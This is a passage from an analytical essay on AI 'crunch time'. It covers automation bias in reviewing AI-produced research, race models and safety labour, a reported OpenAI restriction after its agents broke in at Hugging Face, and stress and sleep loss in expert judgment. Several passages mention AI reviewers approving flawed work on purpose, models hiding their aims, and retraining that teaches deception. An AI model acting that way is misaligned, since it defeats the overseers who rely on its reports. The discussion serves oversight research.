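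Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites one study that found more reliance under time limits and another that found less. The effect may depend on the task. Someone in a hurry might ignore an optional aid, but a reviewer can't ignore an AI that produced the research under review.

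The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a newer experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a research result takes far more work than correcting a label, and people who work at AI companies presumably tend to think well of AI.

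Language models explain themselves fluently, which adds a difficulty that older automation didn't have. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that such explanations make advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Explanations are therefore more likely to reduce over-reliance on code with clear tests than on an argument about whether ten experiments on small models tell us anything about a large one.

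### Using AI to check the work

AI could do the checking too. It doesn't get tired, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and it could warn people when they are about to accept something too quickly. Some of this already works. Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs.

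For this to remove the bottleneck, the AI reviewers have to make different mistakes from the AI researchers and from each other. Suppose each reviewer catches a third of the errors. Ten reviewers would let through fewer than 2% of errors if their misses were independent, but two-thirds if they all missed the same ones. Using models from different companies might help, although those models learn from much of the same text.

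The reviewers also have to be honest. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The second reason no longer holds if the suspect is capable enough. An AI with aims of its own could approve flawed work on purpose, so people would need evidence about the reviewer's motives as well as its accuracy.

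A company could ask AI to pick out the few results that people most need to read. That would shorten the queue, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the AI's judgment of what matters, which is itself hard to check.

People can test some of this before they need to rely on it. Carlsmith suggests hiding recent results in a specialised field from an AI, then seeing whether scientists from outside that field can use the AI to reach the right answers. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise in which one team hides errors in a whole body of research and another team uses AI to look for them. Good results would make the reply much stronger, at least for the kinds of error researchers thought to plant.

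AI advice would also have to make people more accurate, not just more confident. One method with some support is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. But this takes time. If it cut the number of results a team could check from ten a day to nine, and the team received 8.9 a day, the average delay would rise from less than a day to ten days.

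## Would competition leave room for safety work?

Careful review takes labour that a company could instead spend on making its AI more capable. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the most likely way for the crunch-time plan to fail is that companies never move much of their AI labour to safety, because they would be under enormous pressure to keep up with competitors. She also thinks misaligned AI might deliberately do its safety work badly, but considers that less likely.

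### How much labour would safety get?

Cotra imagines a company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people, only 100 of whom (0.1%) work on safety. Those 100 could still outnumber the company's entire human safety staff, so the company could truthfully announce that it was doing more safety research than ever.

Assigning a larger share of workers to safety would give it far more labour but slow the company down. The last column below shows how much longer the company would take to cross a gap that would otherwise take 4.8 months, if all the other workers do capabilities research and the pace of that research is proportional to their number.

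| Share for safety | Safety workers | Other workers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 99,900 | a few hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 16 days |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4.8 months |

Raising safety's share of labour from 0.1% to 1% gives it ten times as much labour and causes a delay of less than two days. The actual delay could be even shorter, because chips also limit progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that halving the computing power for capabilities research lengthens an 18-month transition by only about four months.

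Cotra found no such percentages in the companies' plans. One likely reason is that a published figure would bind a company but not its rivals. OpenAI's 20% promise to its Superalignment team was an exception, and it didn't go well.

Another reason is that nobody has a clear definition of safety research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment method, but it was also key to making chatbots useful. A company that promised 10% could probably meet much of the target by relabelling work it already did. Cotra thinks a law requiring 50% would need auditors who could tell what each team was really doing, and regulators don't have that expertise. A contract between companies to spend 50% each would probably raise antitrust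 problems.

She would rather see companies raise the share steadily and report it, since large corporations are bad at sudden changes. Their current habits are not encouraging. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a former senior OpenAI employee told The Irish Times that getting resources for research outside the company's main bets was very difficult, though the employee was describing such research in general, not safety in particular.

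Devoting a large share of computing power to safety might also reduce risk less than people hope. In Gan's model, three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe during the transition. Making each company raise its safety share from 5% to 25% lowers that chance only to 53.6%. Putting the same limit on all three companies' capabilities research lowers it to 4.1%, by stretching the transition from 18 months to 69.

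Gan took the 75% from a scenario rather than estimating it. The model also assumes that five times as much computing power makes safety learning only about 62% faster, and that safety research becomes no more productive as AI improves. People who favour automated alignment research are counting on that last assumption being wrong, so the model can't be used to tell whether their plan would work.

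### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

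A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

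s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this is above 1

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. A team's shortcuts on safety are then less likely to cause a disaster, but they help it just as much in the race.

Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
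|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by skimping on safety. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team only needs to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but not in a close race.

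These effects don't always hold. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking big risks. Halving enmity to 0.5 also makes a large difference, lowering the 42% in the table to 23%.

The result depends on the assumptions that the first AI decides everything and that any added safety slows a team down. The teams also choose only once, so they can't watch each other, respond or make a deal.

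*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that last restriction. In its model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

In the simplest version, the risk per year is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, β the rate at which a rival's full-speed development shrinks them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm would do better by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never did. Between these two levels, the firms could end up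 either racing or keeping to a safe pace.

For example, if α is 20% a year, β is 10% and g is one half, the thresholds are 5% and 10% a year. If profits responded five times as strongly to AI progress, the thresholds would rise to 25% and 50%, so a commercial boom makes restraint harder even if the danger stays the same.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain here, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowledge of rivals raises the risk, because the teams in their model could use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety.

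Even this model doesn't guarantee restraint late in a race. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which the shared disaster cancels out of each player's decision and players race however bad it would be. A lot depends on whether a company believes that slowing down would change what its rivals do.

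### What a lead buys

A developer three months ahead of its nearest rival can delay by at most three months before it loses first place, unless the rival slows down too. It could take the delay as a single pause or spread it out. Under the labour table's assumptions, a three-month lead would let it put about 38% of its AI labour into safety throughout the 4.8-month window, and a one-month lead would allow about 17%.

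Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins. Even so, 17% is far more than the 0.1% in her example, so competition alone would not force a company down to that share. But the company would have to give up its whole lead without knowing exactly how far behind its rivals were.

A three-month lead may not allow much research either. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Since the largest runs can take three months or more, a single restart could use up the lead.

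*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an informal 2025 plan for a responsible AI developer, recommends that the developer save its lead over rivals for late in the race. The developer should scale up about as fast as it can until AI makes AI software research at least three times faster. Slowing down earlier would leave it with weaker AI to help with safety, and rivals probably wouldn't slow down too. After that point, the risks grow and slowing down becomes more worthwhile. If no coordinated pause is possible, the developer's last resort is to slow down alone and let others overtake it, which might at least make its warnings more credible.

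This only works if the lead lasts until the developer needs it. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is too weak for that. If a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. A thief with the finished model would catch up at once, and the company would lose the lead that allowed it to wait.

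Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. The 2025 plan differs from him on slowing down early but also makes security an early priority, because some of the strongest protections have to be built into the chips and take years to develop.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI's response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rare example of a partial slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it required all work with Astra to move to more secure environments.

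OpenAI reported that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by about 2%.

Restricting one model mostly moved the work to other models. This may well have made the work safer, since the restriction was meant to keep a potentially dangerous model in a secure place. The restriction probably did much less to slow research overall, because researchers who find a better training method on a weaker model can often use it on the stronger one once the restriction ends.

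The data cover only one week of reinforcement learning at one company. By contrast, when OpenAI took a broader measure in July and temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on, computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply. So a partial pause can slow progress if researchers can't move their work elsewhere.

It could also help safety directly, if the company decided in advance where the freed computing power would go. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, but it did not publish how much of the 17.2% went to safety. OpenAI concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up.

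### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. It acknowledged that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Pachocki, who signed it, went further in September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. A week later, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

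The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September and committed six AI and chip companies to safety controls and audits. But it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

Kokotajlo proposes a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. It would ban rapid intelligence explosions, make AI companies publish their research and let other companies and countries catch up. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and he thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

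The deal would also need safeguards in case it collapsed. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so a new race might start with ten or even 100 times as much computing power, and the window would be shorter than if nobody had waited. Kokotajlo proposes making new data centres easy to destroy, for example by giving each country a switch that disables the other's.

He and his co-authors put the chance of something like this happening at only 5–20%. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. Many American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would instead hand the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

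Safety can also be an argument against stopping. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. These models could secure important computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new kinds of protection. If careful developers stop and others don't, those defences might not be ready in time. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

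Cotra's version of a pause avoids part of this problem. Companies would stop using most of their AI labour to build more capable AI and would instead use their existing systems for defence. She might even let capabilities advance a little further if that made AI much better at, for example, protecting people from pandemics. This would be enough against attackers using today's models but might not be enough against an attacker with a much stronger model, so the case for a pause depends heavily on who else joins it.

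## How do time pressure and acute stress change expert judgment?

Someone deciding during crunch time whether to stop a training run might have an hour instead of a week, and might also believe that a wrong answer could ruin the company or do much worse. Time pressure limits how much evidence a person can consider. Acute stress, the short-term reaction to a threat, can change how people think even when they have plenty of time. The two problems need different remedies, because extra time may not help a frightened person much and calming that person doesn't extend the deadline.

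### Deciding with less time

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a person has to say whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right. Each moment brings a little noisy evidence, which pushes a running total up or down, and the person answers when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. Let v be the drift, the average rate at which evidence favours the right answer, let σ be the amount of noise, and put the thresholds at +a and −a. If the total starts at zero, then

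accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/σ²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(va/σ²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With drift and noise both set to 1, the model gives these results, in arbitrary units of time:

| Thresholds | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| ±1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| ±2 | 98% | 1.93 |

Moving the thresholds from ±1 to ±0.5 saves about 70% of the time but raises the error rate from 12% to 27%. Smaller time savings add fewer errors. The review team that cleared its backlog by spending one-sixth less time on each result would see its error rate rise from 12% to about 14%, and it might well not notice the increase.

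Accurate judgments take much longer when the evidence is weak. If the drift fell to a tenth of its former value, reaching 88% accuracy would take 100 times as long. That is discouraging for questions about a model's hidden aims, where any single test may reveal very little.

The model fits simple choices that people make in a second or two. It is only an analogy for decisions like a safety review, in which people can look for better evidence, change the question or think of a third option.

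Chess is closer to real expert work, and a computer can score the moves. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and E. S. Hearst used a chess program to find blunders by the same 23 grandmasters in slow ("classical") and rapid games. Chabris reports in *Selected Publications* that rapid chess led to substantially more blunders, and larger ones.

The psychologist Fernand Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. The grandmasters had about three minutes per move in classical games and less than 30 seconds in rapid ones, yet their blunders rose by only 36.5%, from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves. A blunder generally meant a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. In games of 40 moves, each player would make about one blunder every five classical games or every three and a half rapid ones. Gobet argues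 that grandmasters must rely heavily on recognising patterns, because if they mainly calculated ahead, their play would have worsened more.

The count probably understates how much hurrying harms play, though. Gobet notes that the program caught only gross tactical mistakes, while top players arguably lose more games by accumulating small errors.

Other chess studies also disagree about how much time matters. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Garry Kasparov, a top grandmaster, played only slightly worse against about half a dozen grandmasters at once than in ordinary tournament games. In 2012, Moxley and colleagues varied how long expert players could think before choosing a move in complex positions, and the results favoured thinking longer, according to eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012).

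Weaker chess players seem to have less reason to trust their first idea. When Raab and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with slightly lower-rated players, the first move these players thought of was no longer clearly better than their later ideas. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (2022) reports that less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Nobody rates people on how well they judge whether an AI is safe, so it is hard to know whether alignment researchers are more like the grandmasters or the weaker players.

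The shortage of time also affects some decisions more than others. In a window of 4.8 months, or about 146 days, a company that spent three extra days on each of its five most important decisions would use about 10% of the window. The company could choose to accept that loss of time, but reviewers who receive nearly ten results a day can't spend three extra days on each one.

### Deciding under threat

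In 1987, the psychologist Giora Keinan published an experiment that separated stress from lack of time. Keinan had 101 undergraduates solve decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some worked under a stressor they could control, some under one they could not, and some under none. The stressed students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Control over the stressor made no difference. How students searched was related to whether they answered correctly.

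In terms of the drift-diffusion model, the stressed students behaved as if they had lowered their thresholds, although nothing required them to hurry. A company could make the same mistake when deciding whether to release a model. It might debate only whether to release the model or hold it back, without considering a third option, such as running one more test or giving the model to a few outside testers.

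Keinan's experiment was small, but there is much more evidence on how stress affects the mental abilities that careful decisions require. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants. The stressors ranged from distressing videos to an hour of mock captivity as a prisoner of war, and many studies used pain or had participants perform in front of evaluators.

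The table gives their estimates as Hedges' g, the difference between the stressed and unstressed averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts each estimate into the average stressed person's rank among 100 unstressed people, counting from the bottom and assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Ability | What it involves | g | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | −0.197 | 42nd |
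| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule or way of thinking | −0.300 | 38th |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | −0.208 | 42nd |
| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual action | +0.296 | 62nd |

The average unstressed person would be at about the 50th percentile, so these changes are fairly small. Stress impaired performance more on tasks that placed a heavy load on working memory, where the effect was −0.303, than on tasks with a lighter load, where it was −0.049 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For heavy loads in the most carefully controlled studies, Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of about −0.52, which would put the average stressed person around the 30th percentile. More severe stressors also impaired working memory more.

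A reviewer checking whether ten reassuring papers all rest on one assumption has to keep the papers in mind together, then be willing to stop treating them as independent. That takes working memory and flexibility, and it is probably closer to the harder tasks than to the easier ones. The flexibility estimate is the less certain of the two, since it comes from only six studies with 280 participants and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.58 to −0.02.

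The tasks behind the improvement in response inhibition measure whether someone can hold back a quick response when a signal appears. This has little to do with cancelling an expensive training run, so the result gives little reason to expect that stress will help people stop work when they may need to in crunch time. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that the meta-analysis had misclassified the inhibition tasks, so its split between harm and benefit might be misleading. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the classification followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support. This dispute doesn't affect the result for flexibility.

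Stress also seems to change what people choose. Starcke and Brand (2012), in *Decision-making under stress*, point out that many decisions are themselves stressful, so someone who starts out calm may not stay calm. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a later meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty, which found significant effects of stress only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. Stress may change the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and so draw people towards large, immediate gains and away from thinking about losses. Another possible explanation is that stressed people fail to consider some of their options, as Keinan's students did.

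Releasing a model before a rival brings a large immediate gain and risks a later loss, so it may be the kind of decision that stress makes worse. But stress had no clear overall effect on impatience across 11 other studies, which measured whether people preferred money now to more money later.

The effect of stress may also depend on how people see the situation. *Decisions Under Distress* separates challenge, in which people find a situation demanding but think they can cope, from threat, in which the demands seem greater than their resources. Shields and colleagues cite an experiment in which stress improved decision-making. A team that thinks it can fix a safety problem in time might therefore make better decisions than an equally busy team that thinks it can't.

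Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single, recent stressor. Imposing chronic stress on people would be difficult and perhaps unethical, so these estimates are little help in predicting the effects of months of crunch time, when lost sleep would matter too. Also, Keinan's participants were students solving unfamiliar problems, and stress may impair experts less on problems they know well.

### What threat does to groups

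A threat can also change who gets heard. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations tend to become more rigid when something threatens their vital interests. They take in less information through fewer channels, and control moves up to fewer people. They then fall back on what they have learned to do best, which at an AI company might well be training a better model.

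A threat's effect on a group depends on where its members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. If a rival is about to overtake a company but the staff think they can still win, the theory predicts that they will rally behind their leaders, press one another to agree and pay less attention to people who propose something different. Some of this will feel like good teamwork. If the staff instead blame the company's own failings, or expect to lose, the theory predicts that they will become less united and more willing to dissent, and that leaders will lose some control.

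A company in crunch time could face both kinds of threat in the same week, for example if it discovered a flaw in its own safety tests just as a rival announced a stronger model. Which reaction would be stronger is unclear, but leaders could influence it by how they describe the problem. If they present a failed safety test mainly as something that helps a competitor, staff may unite when leaders need them to raise objections.

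Staw and colleagues allowed that rigidity can be appropriate when conditions change only gradually, because a response that worked before may still be right. Rigidity becomes dangerous when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies, as would likely happen in an intelligence explosion.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. Staw and colleagues built their case from existing research, and most of their evidence about individuals dates from the 1940s and 1950s. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed the research that followed in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) and concluded that scholars had done little to develop the theory and often strayed from its assumptions. Researchers still need to establish which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

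At least one early experiment found evidence against the theory. Researchers reprimanded the leaders of some groups for their group's performance on a creative task. These groups then performed no worse than groups whose leaders were not reprimanded, although members other than the leaders rated the atmosphere lower. A reprimand is a mild threat compared with losing a company, so this result doesn't refute the theory.

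### When fast intuition works

Some experts decide quickly in real danger, and apparently decide well. In the 1980s, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about difficult, non-routine incidents. The 26 commanders had an average of 23 years of experience, according to Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*. The researchers examined 156 decisions and found signs that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12%. In over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what usually works.

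According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commanders then imagined carrying out the first plausible option to see whether it would work in the fire they faced. If they found a problem, they changed the plan, or moved on to the next most plausible option if the problem had no easy fix.

The commanders acted before considering every alternative, as Keinan's stressed students mistakenly did, but years of fighting fires had taught the commanders which option to consider first. The students were facing an unfamiliar problem and had no such experience to draw on.

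The interviews are limited evidence because they depend on what commanders remembered, and because researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by reputation or past success, without measuring their choices against the best possible ones. Experts with excellent equipment also fail. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner.

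Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein, who spent his studying how well it can work, expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Firefighting largely meets both conditions, because there are usually signs that a building is about to collapse. Nursing also meets them in some respects. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

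Experts can't reliably tell from their own confidence whether their judgment is sound. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often reflects how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is poor. Weak evidence that repeats the same point therefore tends to make people overconfident. Ten safety papers that agree because they share a bad assumption could have this effect.

### Do alignment decisions meet the two conditions?

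The table applies the two conditions to five decisions that a company might face in crunch time, and some of the decisions meet them. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has measured how good researchers' intuitions about these decisions are.

| Decision | Reliable cues? | Practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training run broken? | Mostly | Yes, often within hours or days |
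| Will this method still reduce sycophancy on new tests? | Some | Yes, within days or weeks |
| Did this agent cheat to raise its score? | Some | Only when somebody finds out |
| Is a more capable model hiding its aims? | Unknown | Almost none |
| Should the company pause for a month? | Few | Almost none |

A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs can probably trust a feeling that one of them looks wrong. But that researcher has probably never seen a highly capable model with hidden aims, at least not knowingly. Pauses are rare too, and nobody can see what would have happened if the company had chosen differently.

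Kahneman and Klein warn that people who are skilled at one part of a job may assume the skill extends to the rest. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an alignment researcher whose hunches about broken code keep proving right may feel just as sure about a model's motives, and colleagues would have reason to believe them.

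Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. Alignment researchers could make a similar mistake. If they retrain a model every time it fails an honesty test, it will eventually pass, and they may gain confidence in their methods even if, as Byrnes feared, they have only taught it to deceive more skilfully.

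Fire commanders also had the advantage that fires behave much as they did 20 years ago. If AI progress ran at ten times its earlier pace, models would change as much in six months as they used to in five years. Some lessons from six months ago would still apply, but it would be hard to know in advance which ones.

A company could try to replace intuition with a fixed formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies, about as good in 65 and worse in eight. It did well partly because it applied weak cues consistently. But a formula needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that don't change too quickly. A company might use one to help decide which results reviewers should read first, but can't yet use one to determine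 whether a new kind of model is hiding its aims, because there is no collection of such models with known answers.

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to test its methods using deliberately misaligned models. These models could also give people some of the missing practice. Researchers could mix them with ordinary models and have colleagues try to tell them apart. The colleagues would get a clear answer to each guess the same day. Repeated drills might build their skill, but, as with planted errors, only at catching problems researchers already know how to produce.

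## What do lost sleep and long hours do over weeks and months?

Some people at AI companies already work as if crunch time had begun. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises BBC interviews with current and former employees. Some at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that last for weeks. One former OpenAI employee said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks. These are a few people's accounts, so they can't show how common such weeks are. Neither company responded to the BBC.

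A 90-hour week means nearly 13 hours of work a day, or 15 with one day off. Someone who works 15 hours and needs another four for meals, travel and everything else has five left for sleep.

People who test AI from outside the companies are under strain too. In *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, the Korean journalist 이 (2026) relayed a Financial Times report from September that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, had taken leave for mental health reasons or gone to counselling. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each release and to how fast the technology was spreading and improving. Shorter hours would help only with the strain from testing.

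Some of the strain may come from the testing itself. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that people who pose as malicious users to get harmful outputs from a model can suffer psychological harm, and that employers should treat this as a workplace safety problem.

### Two weeks of short nights

In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. For two weeks, 13 spent four hours a night in bed, 13 spent six hours and nine spent eight. The other 13 went three nights without sleep.

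People on the 14-night schedules took a set of tests every two hours while awake. One was a ten-minute reaction test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse of attention. Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003) report in *Sleep debt* that lapses kept increasing over the 14 days, most in the four-hour group and only marginally in the eight-hour group. According to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the six-hour group became about as impaired as people who had missed a night's sleep. The worst deficits in the experiment matched those seen after two nights without sleep.

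The participants mostly didn't notice. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed, and did not clearly differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups. The rise was about one point on the rating scale, according to Soon, compared with more than two points after three days awake.

A researcher who asks "am I too tired to sign this off?" may give much the same answer on day 14 as on day three, even though their attention was considerably better on day three. They might even take the steady feeling as a sign that they have adapted. A rule that tells people to go home when they feel exhausted would therefore miss many who should go home. Hours of work and sleep are a better basis for a rule because people can count them.

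The experiment also suggested that an average person can stay alert for about 15.84 hours after at least four hours' sleep, and that the running total of waking hours beyond that predicts lapses fairly well. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours a day, so they add about 2.2 hours to the total each day and 30 hours in two weeks. With four hours' sleep, the two-week total is about 58 hours. The rule fails for very short nights, as Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) found that people allowed only two hours in bed did worse than it predicted.

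Later work complicates the finding that people don't notice the effects of lost sleep. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* describes a three-week experiment in which people on restricted sleep noticed a decline, rating their alertness at 81 on average in the first week and 53 in the third. Meanwhile, their average reaction time roughly quadrupled, from 369 to 1,511 milliseconds.

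But how they did depended enormously on when the researchers tested them. At the best combination of body clock and time since waking, they reacted in 297 milliseconds, about as fast as the control group, and rated themselves slightly more alert than the control group did. At the worst combination, they took 2,614 milliseconds and the control group took 571. A tired person could thus feel fine in the late morning, be fine, and on that basis agree to supervise something at three the next morning. (The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a night shift.)

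Sleeping five hours a night, which is what the 90-hour week with one day off left, may be much worse than sleeping six and a half. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared the two over two weeks. In the first week, lapses of attention increased at the same rate in both groups. In the second week, they increased about 2.7 times as fast as before in the five-hour group, while the other group's rate hardly changed.

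A day off after a week of short nights would not fully repair the damage. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, 142 adults had five nights of four hours in bed, then one recovery night of varying length. Even ten hours in bed that night did not fully restore their attention. Naps may prevent some of the harm. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* followed people with a sleep debt through the working week. By Friday, those who didn't nap slowed down during testing, while the nappers showed no significant slowing.

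Some people cope with lost sleep far better than others. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that vulnerability to sleep loss behaves like a stable trait. In *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*, a study of 15 young men, the less vulnerable had no significant increase in lapses. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions during 45 days* reports that attention during a simulated space mission was worse after five hours' sleep than after eight, but the difference was not significant among the best-performing third. A modest effect could easily go undetected in samples this small.

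AI companies may well attract and keep people who can work on little sleep. The danger is that they then set the schedule for everyone else.

### Mistakes that tired people make

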